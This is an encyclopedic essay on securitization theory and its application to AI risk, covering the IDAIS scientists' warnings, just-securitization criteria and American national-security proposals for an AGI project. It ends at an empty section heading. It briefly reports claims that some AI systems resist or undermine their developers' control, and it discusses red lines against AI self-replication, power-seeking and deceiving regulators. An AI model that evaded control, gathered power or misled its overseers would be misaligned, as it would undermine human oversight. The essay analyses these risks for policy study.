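# Securitization and desecuritization of AI risk in international politics

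## Securitization theory and its terms

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, serious enough to justify measures outside the normal rules of politics. Researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, above all Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and other scholars call them the Copenhagen School. Wæver, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde wrote the standard statement of the theory, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Balzacq notes in *Securitization Theory* (2011), Wæver took the word from banking, where it has the unrelated meaning of turning loans into assets that investors can trade.

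Scholars have since applied the theory to HIV/AIDS, terrorism, environmental damage, the Chinese government's campaign against the Falun Gong movement and, more recently, AI. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and company heads have described AI as a danger to their country or to humanity. Scholars can use securitization theory to examine what these speakers did by describing AI this way, and whether the people whose agreement mattered accepted it.

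Security had traditionally meant a state's capacity to defend itself against military attack, and in the 1980s many writers wanted to extend the concept to poverty, human rights and the environment. Securitization theory began as an objection to their approach. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that these writers still assumed, like the people they criticized, that security exists in the world before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He proposed to study instead what happens when somebody calls something a security issue.

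### Saying as doing

Securitization theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of how people do things by speaking. In *How to Do Things with Words*, lectures published as a book in 1962, he pointed out that many sentences perform an action instead of describing something. Saying "I do" at a wedding brings about a marriage, and saying "I name this ship" gives the ship its name. Such sentences cannot be true or false, but they can go wrong. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, lists Austin's conditions for avoiding this, which philosophers call felicity conditions. There must be a conventional procedure with a conventional effect. The right people must carry it out in the right circumstances, correctly and completely, so a passer-by cannot name a ship by smashing a bottle against its hull. The participants should also have the thoughts and intentions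 that go with the procedure and act on them afterwards.

Wæver held that the word "security" works in the same way when a representative of the state applies it to a problem. He based this on the word's history. In politics, security concerns states challenging one another's sovereignty and defending their own, which is more than the everyday sense of being safe. A state in such a contest claims the right to use any means, because defeat would leave it unable to decide any other question for itself. An official who calls a wave of strikes or an influx of refugees a security problem invokes this history, and so claims for the state a special right to do whatever will block the development.

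This does not mean that the dangers are imaginary. A foreign army that crosses the border is dangerous however it is described, and Wæver grants that a state needs military strength to resist it. He claims that a danger's size does not make it a security problem. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, compares traffic accidents with terrorism: accidents kill many more people each year, yet most societies take them as a given, while governments since September 2001 have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars.

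In Wæver's view, elites securitize issues, and they do so on behalf of institutions. He quotes Thomas Hobbes, who held that the sovereign, who must keep the peace, also judges what endangers it and how to defend it. Rulers can easily use this power for their own ends. Wæver does not think critics can stop them by appealing to some authentic security of "the people", because every attempt to define one independently of elites has failed.

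### The parts of a securitization

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde distinguish between the people and things involved in securitization. Communist Eastern Europe during the Cold War, which Wæver calls the clearest illustration of the idea, had all of them.

The *securitizing actor* is whoever declares that something's existence is threatened. Anybody can try, but ministers, generals and party leaders have more authority than most people. In the communist states of Eastern Europe, the actors were the ruling elites.

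The *referent object* is what the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. It is usually a state, though Critical Legal Thinking also mentions a religious community, an industry, a single local species and the planet's climate. The Eastern leaders spoke for the socialist order and tied its survival to their own.

The *threat* is whatever the actor says could destroy the referent object. Nuclear weapons had largely frozen the military front in Europe, but the Eastern governments feared change from below and saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible source of it. Traditionally, a threat also has a will behind it, because security grew out of contests between states. Wæver, following Buzan, notes that most environmental threats lack one, so environmental security differs from military security more than it seems to. A warning about AI may concern a rival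 government that uses the technology, an unintended accident, or a system that acts outside human direction, and only the first plainly fits the traditional idea of a threat.

The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. It may be a public, a parliament, a circle of officials or other states. In Communist Eastern Europe, ordinary citizens were hardly part of it. When a crisis came, the party sacrificed the old leader and a new one called for order to be restored. The inner circle backed him more because of his position than because of the merits of his claim.

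*Extraordinary measures* are actions that break the normal rules, supposedly justified by the threat. The Eastern governments restricted exchange with the West and repressed unrest, and as a last resort they could rely on what Wæver calls "friends with tanks".

The claim is only a *securitizing move*, an attempt at securitization, until the audience accepts it. Wæver's account of 1989 illustrates the difference. Economic failure had weakened the communist regimes, but they had long lacked legitimacy without falling, so he doubts that the economy alone explains the collapse. The new element was a loss of support within the elites. The call to order that had worked in earlier crises was still available, but in the final crisis nobody wanted to step forward and issue it, and it no longer had a following.

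### Into emergency and out of it

Securitization theory places issues on a scale. At one end are non-political issues, which do not concern the state and which the public mostly does not debate. Next are issues in *normal politics*, where governments make decisions and spend money, and people debate an issue and weigh it against other goods, under established rules. At the other end are securitized issues, which someone has lifted above those rules. Later scholars added riskification, in which governments take lasting precautions against conditions that could lead to harm, without treating them as an enemy to defeat.

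In *desecuritization*, an issue returns from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining or drops off the security agenda. This differs from making people secure. Wæver treats security and insecurity as two versions of one situation, in which people see a threat to survival and either have an answer to it or do not. Desecuritization takes them out of that situation, so that they stop discussing the issue as a threat to survival.

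Détente, the easing of relations between East and West from the 1960s on, was a deliberate attempt at this. Willy Brandt's West German government offered the Eastern regimes stability, reasoning that a government with fewer threats to point to has fewer excuses for repression. The German scholar Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges. Wæver thinks the policy softened the Eastern societies enough to make the revolutions of 1989 possible, but did not itself cause them.

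He summarized his preference as "less security, more politics", and the Copenhagen School has mostly kept to that view. Its members worry that labeling an issue a security matter puts the state at the center of every solution and invites escalation. One state's precautions can look like preparations for attack to its neighbors, who then take precautions of their own, leaving everyone less safe (the security dilemma). Critics answer that ordinary political bargaining is too slow for some grave dangers. They usually have climate change in mind, and want governments to securitize it to mobilize the necessary resources.

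### Threats to more than one state

Wæver wrote in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state, and that phrases such as "international security" had no tradition or literature of their own. This focus on the state corresponds to *national securitization*, in which the referent object is a state and the threat is usually a rival.

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) loosened their school's focus on states and similar groups. The school had concentrated on such groups because they easily cast each other as threats, whereas an actor who speaks for the whole international system has trouble finding an audience. But Buzan and Wæver now saw more securitization between the single state and the whole system than their earlier work had allowed for. They called it *macrosecuritization*, meaning securitization with a referent object larger than a state.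 The Cold War is the usual example, because each side claimed to defend a way of life that reached far beyond its own borders, and many local conflicts became aligned with that claim.

Hobson (2023) points out in *Existential security* that some macrosecuritizations potentially take the planet or the whole of humanity as their referent object. When the referent object is humanity, this is *humanity securitization*. The difficulty over the audience then becomes acute, because humanity has no parliament to accept the claim and no government to receive special powers. In practice, the speaker has to win over states one by one, and each state has its own national security to look after.

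### Do the words do it, or the audience?

Users of the theory have argued for two decades about whether security is a speech act like naming a ship, where the right person's words are enough, or whether an audience must also accept them. The Copenhagen School said both, and Stritzel (2007) was among those who found its combination of speech act, actor and audience unstable. Balzacq distinguished two ways of resolving the problem, a "philosophical" reading that stays close to Austin and his own "sociological" one.

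Balzacq makes three objections to the philosophical reading. First, it reduces security to a fixed procedure, like a wedding or a bet, whereas real politicians persuade with metaphor, emotion, silence and even lies, and their chances depend on the circumstances and on how much power the speaker and listener each have. Second, it treats the audience as given and receptive, whereas he thinks actors and audiences shape each other and a researcher has to find out case by case who the audience is. Third, it leaves out everything that happens without a speech. Balzacq thinks security problems can grow out of practices whose participants never meant to create one, a view he shares with the Paris School, which studies the routines of officials and police.

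Vuori defends the philosophical reading with Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts and perlocutionary effects. Saying "I promise to pay you" performs the *illocutionary* act of promising, which by convention places the speaker under an obligation. The promise may also reassure the listener. That is a *perlocutionary* effect, a change in someone's feelings, beliefs or conduct that no convention can guarantee. Vuori gives deterrence as an example of something purely perlocutionary, because a government can utter any threat but no rule of language makes the other side afraid.

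Vuori argues that securitization has an illocutionary core, in that it changes who may do what. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", which also describes how a piece of paper comes to count as money. In securitization, a development comes to count as a security threat in a particular political setting, and that status brings permissions and duties. An actor may also frighten or persuade people, but scholars who don't separate these effects from the change in permissions and duties overlook that change. They also lose sight of who is responsible, because if context produces securitization, nobody in particular has done it.

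Vuori's defense of the philosophical reading is stronger than caricatures of that reading suggest. He accepts that the new powers exist only where others recognize them, and that the same sentence can be a different act in different circumstances. He also distinguishes an audience that can lend moral support from one that can confer rights, such as a legislature. The remaining dispute is mostly about which effects to study, and Balzacq concedes that the two readings are ideal types and that most research mixes them.

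The mixture is probably unavoidable, as the 1989 example illustrates. Wæver explains the collapse by the fact that nobody would issue a call to order. Many historians would put more weight on Moscow's decision not to send troops, and a sociological reader would add that the local elites knew of that decision, which may be why none of them wanted to issue the call.

### What would count as success

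The choice of reading matters most in judging whether a securitization succeeded. Suppose a prime minister tells parliament that a new disease threatens the nation's survival, parliament votes emergency powers, and the government never uses them. On the philosophical reading, the securitization succeeded on the day of the vote, because the government's rights changed then. Others would say that it stalled. Floyd (2019), in *Framework*, lists among the theory's contested points whether securitizing language is enough or policy action has to follow.

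If parliament applauds the speech and polls show alarm, but nobody receives any new power, a sociological study could reasonably report a partial success because beliefs changed. For Vuori, the speech would have won moral support but left the government's rights unchanged. If there is no speech, and a customs office starts to treat certain goods as dangerous through its forms and licenses, Balzacq can count that as securitization, but on the philosophical reading there is no act to examine.

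Vuori insists that changed behavior cannot be the test of whether an issue has been securitized, because governments sometimes take harsh measures against a threat without having securitized it, and sometimes securitize an issue and then do little. He would call a move that meets the conventions "satisfied" and reserve "success" for whether it served the purpose behind it. In the more common usage, that of the 1998 book, success means that the audience accepted the claim. He also notes that acceptance comes in degrees, since no political speech convinces a whole audience, and that even a failed move changes the setting for the next speaker's move.

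The two readings call for different evidence. On the philosophical reading, the evidence lies in speeches where someone names a threat to survival and claims a right to exceptional means, and then in the laws, mandates or orders by which a body with the authority to do so grants that right. On the sociological reading, it lies with the audience and its surroundings, in votes, polls, budgets, the habits of agencies and the circumstances that made people receptive. A joint declaration by governments is fairly weak evidence on either reading. It shows that they agreed on the wording, but it may show little else unless the words confer a power or a duty, or somebody goes on to act differently.

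For AI, the first main stage covers the public warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit that November. The second is the Paris summit of February 2025. The third covers the AI incidents of 2026 and the United Nations Security Council meeting that September.

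## The case for treating AI as a threat to humanity

Some scholars and scientists want humanity securitization to succeed. They think AI could kill or permanently disempower people everywhere, that no state can protect itself from this alone, and that governments won't act in time unless they accept the danger as a matter of survival. The political scientist Nathan Sears worked out the general argument in 2020. Since 2023, a group of senior AI researchers from China and the West has been making this argument about AI.

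### Existential security

In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears starts from "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Earlier writers on such dangers had often spoken of security, but Hobson and Corry credit Sears with the first explicit account of what security means when applied to them. He bases his account on securitization theory and compares the two frameworks that governments already had. National security protects states, while human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and repression. Sears finds both inadequate and proposes a third.

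The referent object of existential security is humankind, and its core value is humanity's survival. Sears expects states and global institutions to provide this security through mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan for future generations as well as living ones. Under mutual restraint, states give up something dangerous on the understanding that others do the same. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand a disaster that restraint failed to prevent. For AI, restraint could mean a shared limit on building systems that nobody knows how to control, and resilience could mean hospitals and power grids that keep working through an attack.

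Governments usually pursue national security through arms, alliances and deterrence, and Sears warns that this approach could make threats to humanity worse. For example, two governments racing to develop AI face a version of the security dilemma. Each regards the other's AI as the main danger, so each has a reason to build more powerful systems sooner and to skip tests that would slow it down. If the real danger is loss of control, winning the race is no protection, because the winner's own system may be the one that escapes. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons. It argues that the possibility of nuclear war already puts humanity in an emergency, and that the liberal international order has maintained the nuclear order rather than address that emergency.

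### The scientists' version

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which AI researchers and governance experts draft joint warnings to governments. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, a few months after hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) compares the dialogues to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists to discuss nuclear weapons as "members of the species Man". The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which Gardels credits with influencing several arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the third dialogue, so he isn't a neutral judge of the dialogues' importance, but his comparison describes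 the scientists' ambition well.

Their statements have all the parts of a securitizing move. The scientists are the securitizing actors, humanity is the referent object, and the audience is the world's governments, especially those of the leading AI nations. Over the first four dialogues, the statements described the threat as increasingly close. At Oxford, the signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley). In Venice in September 2024, they wrote that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). In Shanghai in July 2025, they went further and said that some existing systems already have the ability and tendency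 to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes this change and interprets it as greater urgency. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organization whose head signed the Shanghai statement.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused instead on misuse. The signatories asked states to recognize a "common threat" in the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They expected people with minimal skills to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. Loss of control comes up only near the end, among the broader risks ahead. Governments probably find this argument easier to accept, since terrorists and criminals have hostile intentions and every state already treats them as enemies.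 It is also further from Sears's argument, because an attack that shuts down a country's power grid is a disaster for that country but doesn't threaten humanity as a whole.

### What they ask of states

Most of the requests belong to normal politics, where a parliament could debate each one and weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. At Oxford, the scientists asked governments to make developers register their most capable models, submit to independent audits and share their risk assessments. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centers and track AI incidents, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Regulators already make comparable demands of drug companies and airlines.

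Some requests go further. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the Beijing dialogue, the signatories proposed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
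- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The Oxford signatories had already asked governments to require the immediate termination of any system that crosses such a line, and of all its copies. To enforce that, a state would have to be able to shut the system down at once in a company's data centers, and on other people's computers if the company had published the model for download, which would leave a court little time to hear the owners.

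Other proposals would limit what states themselves may decide. The Beijing signatories wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its AI rules pass an international audit. In Venice they called for an eventual international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Both would give outsiders a say over a technology that many governments consider central to their military and economic power.

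States have accepted intrusions of this kind by treaty before, as with nuclear inspections. In the Copenhagen School's theory, extraordinary measures break existing rules, whereas the IDAIS scientists mostly use the language of survival to ask for new ones. They want governments to define in advance even the power to shut systems down. In London they asked for thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. In the text that Tsinghua University published, they wanted a "legal compact" to set these thresholds because voluntary commitments were not enough.

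Governments' reactions to this are harder to establish. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the nonprofit FAR.AI writes that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement. But FAR.AI helped organize the dialogues, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit a government to act.

### When emergency treatment would be permissible

Rita Floyd's just securitization theory provides a test for telling a justified securitization from an unjustified one, which the Copenhagen School's preference for less security does not. She modeled it on just war theory, so it covers how a securitization may begin, how governments may conduct it and when they must end it. In *Just Initiation of Securitization* (2019), Floyd argues that only an objective existential threat permits exceptional measures, whereas Wæver left aside whether the people who call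 something a threat are right.

In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd lists her other conditions for starting securitization. The referent object must deserve protection, which in her theory means that it serves basic human needs. The actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, which she calls macro-proportionality. The securitization must also have a reasonable chance of success.

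Humanity easily qualifies as a referent object, the thing to be protected. A threat can also be securitized without a human enemy. Floyd points out that states fully securitized Covid-19, in words and in conduct, although nobody intended the pandemic.

An objective threat is much harder to establish. The *Symposium introduction* to a set of articles on her theory defines such a threat as a danger that, "with a sufficiently high probability", threatens the survival or essential character of the referent object. The Shanghai signatories can point to systems that resist their developers' controls as evidence of a tendency, but this doesn't establish that any existing system could overpower a society. Researchers disagree widely about how likely future systems are to do so.

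Advocates answer that conclusive evidence may arrive only when it is too late to act. A strict reading of Floyd's conditions could therefore rule out emergency measures at every point, first because the threat is not yet plainly objective, and later because the measures may no longer have a reasonable chance of success. One solution is to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is total, but a government could use the same reasoning to justify emergency powers against almost any catastrophe it can imagine.

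The remaining conditions depend on who acts and how. A government that invokes humanity to slow down a rival lacks the right intention, as does a company head who invokes it to keep out competitors. Delaying a model for tests is a much milder measure than banning a whole line of research, so weaker evidence can justify it. States that act alone are less likely to succeed, because an emergency halt in one country achieves little while developers elsewhere carry on. This favors Sears's mutual restraint.

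On present evidence, Floyd's theory would plausibly permit emergency action against a particular system that had escaped its operators and could cause vast damage, but not yet a standing worldwide emergency. Governments can introduce registration, audits and testing through normal politics, so these measures don't need to meet the theory's conditions for emergency action.

Floyd has since asked when securitization is a duty. In *When is securitization morally required*, she no longer requires a chance of success, but she does require that securitization be a last resort, meaning that less harmful alternatives would not work. That is hard to claim for AI while governments have only begun to try binding rules. In an abstract on the British International Studies Association's website, she also asks whether states owe this duty to people in other countries. If they do, a government whose companies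 build dangerous systems would be accountable to people abroad as well as to its own voters.

### Who speaks for humanity?

In response to Sears, Hobson and Corry regard existential security as itself a securitizing move. In their view, somebody has to define humanity before it can be protected, and past definitions left out people whom the powerful classed as savages. Treating everyone as a single endangered population also hides how unequally people contribute to the dangers and suffer from them. Whoever defines humanity's interest can then choose how to protect it. Hobson and Corry fear that this role will fall to a "global security elite" whose power extends the existing international hierarchy.

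The dialogues partly support this worry. The scientists at the first one came from the United States, Canada, China, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and the London signatories assigned the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. If market access depends on an audit, the states with the largest markets will do most of the enforcing. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the successes Gardels associates with Pugwash, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members.

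In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make the related complaint that people who warn of existential risk favor expert control over democratic deliberation. Their evidence is thin, since they use a single text by one American institute to represent the whole group.

Defenders can reply that the scientists claim to know about the danger and leave the decisions to governments. In Beijing they also asked for institutions that include everyone and share AI's benefits broadly. Rejecting their proposals would not end the hierarchy, either, because a few companies and governments would still make choices that affect everyone. This is a good reply for treaties, since states can negotiate them and refuse to sign. It is weaker for emergency powers, because somebody would have to decide within hours whether a system had crossed a red line, and a body that gives most of the world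 a real voice is unlikely to be that fast.

### A referent object without a rival

Buzan and Wæver observe that states easily cast each other as threats, which gives another reason to doubt that humanity can last as a referent object. People recognize themselves as a group partly by contrast with another group, so a clear rival helps a state to last in that role, but humanity has no such rival.

An AI system that deceives people and evades their control would come closer to being a common enemy than a warming atmosphere does. But fear of such a system wouldn't stop governments from fearing each other, and each may trust its own developers more than its rival's. The Beijing signatories offer a better answer by pointing to the Cold War, when hostile blocs coordinated to avoid nuclear war while remaining rivals. On this view, loyalty to humanity doesn't have to replace loyalty to the state.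 The Venice signatories asked only that states treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their wider competition. Sears, who wrote his dissertation on why such efforts fail, was not confident that states would manage even this.

### Surveillance

People who warn about where emergency powers could lead usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom supposed that some future invention might make it easy for a small group to devastate civilization, and he considered worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as a defense. Hobson and Corry think such conclusions follow when people treat risks as if they were threats, because countless conditions might one day make harm possible. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a parallel appeal for an international agreement, illustrates how the list of dangers can grow, since it includes disinformation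 and mass unemployment alongside engineered pandemics.

Under the scientists' early proposals, inspectors could monitor data centers instead of the general population, because developers train the most advanced models in large data centers, which are few and hard to hide. Such inspections work less well once a dangerous model is widely available. In London the signatories wanted developers of models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities to check users' identities and monitor for misuse, with safeguards for privacy. They also acknowledged that nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it for download, which leaves only its users to monitor.

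## The case for treating AI as a national security matter

The proposals from Sears and the IDAIS scientists depend on rival governments acting together. Advocates of national securitization would rather start with one state, because a state already has a budget, an army and legal power over its companies, which humanity as a whole lacks. The best-known versions of their argument come from the United States, where advocates want to protect the country, often together with its democratic allies, from a China with superior AI. Some also fear losing control of AI and think an American lead offers the best chance of preventing that.

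### What they want to protect, and how

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which compares twenty-five American texts, found that the referent object in the commission's 2019 interim report is the United States and the threat is China. The commissioners treated AI as a strategic asset in a contest between the two countries and leaned toward military responses.

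Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities, by about 2027, and superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, soon afterwards. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, the referent object is the free world, led by the United States. The threat is that the Chinese Communist Party gets superintelligence first, by outbuilding American companies or stealing their work, and uses it to dominate other countries and make its rule permanent.

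Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage superintelligence could give to the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. With weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, the coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and could even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they are launched.

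Aschenbrenner has in mind a government AGI project, which he describes in *IV. The Project*. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to outright nationalization. He has since founded an AI investment firm, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells caution that his professional interests may influence his views.

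Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed a similar project. In the first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They believe China seeks to replace the United States as the leading global power, and they want to protect the country from it. Under their proposal, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of all others, so a chipmaker would have to supply the project before its private customers.

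The most recent statements focus more on dependence on Chinese AI. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees found that American companies already use these models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and almost as good as the best. They regard this as a deliberate Chinese strategy, and in the press release for the *Joint Investigation Report* they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted". They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012. The referent object here is the American economy and its infrastructure. The committees want the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative, track which models are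 in use, and punish developers who illicitly extract capabilities from American models.

The USCC had published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* two days earlier. Its commissioners still see a military threat and report that China's army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). But their recommendations seem closer to ordinary regulation than to a Manhattan Project. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and does not mention an AGI project.

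### A lead as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner uses Covid-19 as his model for rapid state action. In late February 2020, he recalls, almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI to have the same effect. No international body can tax, spend or close businesses on that scale, so even people who worry about humanity as a whole have a reason to direct their warnings to national governments.

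He also argues that a lead gives a country time for safety. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, and their developers may then have to stop and check whether they can still control what they are building. If the check takes six months, a country with a two-year lead finishes it 18 months ahead of its rival, while one with a two-month lead finishes four months behind. The country with the shorter lead will probably skip the check if its leaders believe that the first superintelligence will decide everything.

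A lead over China is of little use if American companies race one another, since each would have to trust the others to wait. Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge partly for this reason and partly because of espionage. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model, so one theft could wipe out the lead. He doubts that private companies can protect their weights from a determined Chinese effort without help from American intelligence agencies.

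Aschenbrenner doesn't think a treaty could do the same job. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough to provide one. He would therefore have the United States negotiate once it had clearly pulled ahead. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and would accept safety rules and limits on its own AI in return. He points to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which American military power ultimately backs, as the precedent.

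The argument is coherent, and it takes loss of control more seriously than most appeals to national security do. But it needs a government that is willing to give up part of its lead. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners who proposed the AGI project, neither sounded as if he planned to do that. Asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, Michael Kuiken said there were risks that "we're gonna have to confront", and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. He didn't say whether anyone could control it. Randall Schriver was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation. By November 2026, Kuiken was the commission's vice chair and Schriver was its chair.

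### Futerman's objection

Gideon Futerman, a researcher who draws on Sears's later work, argues that great powers have usually failed to deal with threats to humanity when they took the approach Aschenbrenner has chosen. Leaders who see AI as a matter of national survival will aim for supremacy and regard a moratorium or a joint international project as a way of losing.

Futerman supports his reading of the essay by counting words. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the risk that AGI poses to humanity.

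Word counts are a crude measure, and these understate Aschenbrenner's worry about AI itself. He devotes a separate part of the essay to controlling systems smarter than people, and he warns that a close race could end in "total self-destruction" even for the winner. Still, Futerman is right about Aschenbrenner's priorities. Aschenbrenner values safety highly but treats it as dependent on winning the race, and he sums up the chapter on China by calling AGI an existential challenge "for the national security of the United States".

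Futerman's more damaging point is that a government with a lead may be unable to use it to slow down. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb program had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government that had raised trillions of dollars by describing AI as a fight for survival would have to desecuritize it, at least partly, before it could slow down. It would have to do so just as the technology was becoming most powerful, while relying on its own security agencies to tell it how far behind the rival was.

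The two also disagree about a pause in AI development, which Aschenbrenner dismisses in a few words. Futerman replies that the high costs the essay estimates would make a pause easier. If only an enormous government project can produce superintelligence, states can delay it by declining to start one. This argument holds only if companies cannot raise the money themselves, and Aschenbrenner expects them to get a long way with private investment before the government steps in.

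### Predicting a race or starting one

Aschenbrenner presents the government project as a forecast, calling his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". Futerman regards the essay as a speech act that helps to create the race it describes. If the essay persuades American officials to start a crash program, the security dilemma gives China a reason to start its own, whatever its original intentions. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the Chinese leadership had yet to "wake up" to AGI, and a publicly recommended American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be likely to get its attention.

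There is some evidence that people listened to him. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could secure such a project, credits the essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Kuiken told Axios that he had put the proposal to his fellow commissioners himself, and did not say where he got it. The essay probably made the recommendation easier to propose, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay caused it.

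The essay's history of the atomic bomb also shows that expert warnings can help to start a race. The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the first people to see that a bomb might be possible, drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, so he was not a neutral forecaster of the program that followed. But his influence was limited. The government at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and it did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941, two years later, when it had further evidence.

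### When one state's defense protects others

Futerman thinks national and humanity securitization compete, because each prioritizes a different referent object. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think whether the two compete depends on the threat and the measure. They use Buzan and Wæver's distinction between a *positive linkage* of national and global security, in which states share a definition of the threat or the referent object, and a *negative linkage*, in which states cast each other as the threat. Under a positive linkage, a measure that a state takes to protect itself can also protect everyone else.

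Their clearest example is biological weapons. A government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its own population might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to build pathogens. Its motive would be purely national, but other countries would also be safer, because an epidemic can cross borders and terrorists who cannot get help from that country's models or DNA suppliers are less able to attack anyone else. Other governments have the same reason to act, since none of them wants private groups to have such weapons. Once several have acted, they can negotiate over the gaps that no country can close alone.

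Protecting model weights is a harder case because the motive is rivalry. The United States could force its AI companies to improve their security so that China cannot copy their best models. The same defenses would keep those models away from terrorists and criminals, and might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities generally. This improved security, Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand, would therefore also benefit people outside the free world. But the benefit shrinks if comparable models are available elsewhere. The House committees' finding that Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier suggests that securing American weights would delay the spread of many capabilities but not prevent it.

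Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also cite the biological weapons programs that states closed on national security grounds before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its program partly to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and this lowered the risk of biological attack for everyone. The example is good evidence that states can choose restraint for national security reasons, but poor evidence for an AGI project, because the United States made itself safer by giving up a dangerous technology, whereas the USCC wanted it to acquire one as fast as possible.

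It is also unclear whether any of these measures needs emergency treatment. Futerman supports better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights, but thinks governments can introduce them through normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a similar view of requiring developers to report on their training and testing. National securitization might get such rules passed sooner, but the agencies that pass them would then be trying to beat a rival as well as reduce the danger.

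### Where the linkage turns negative

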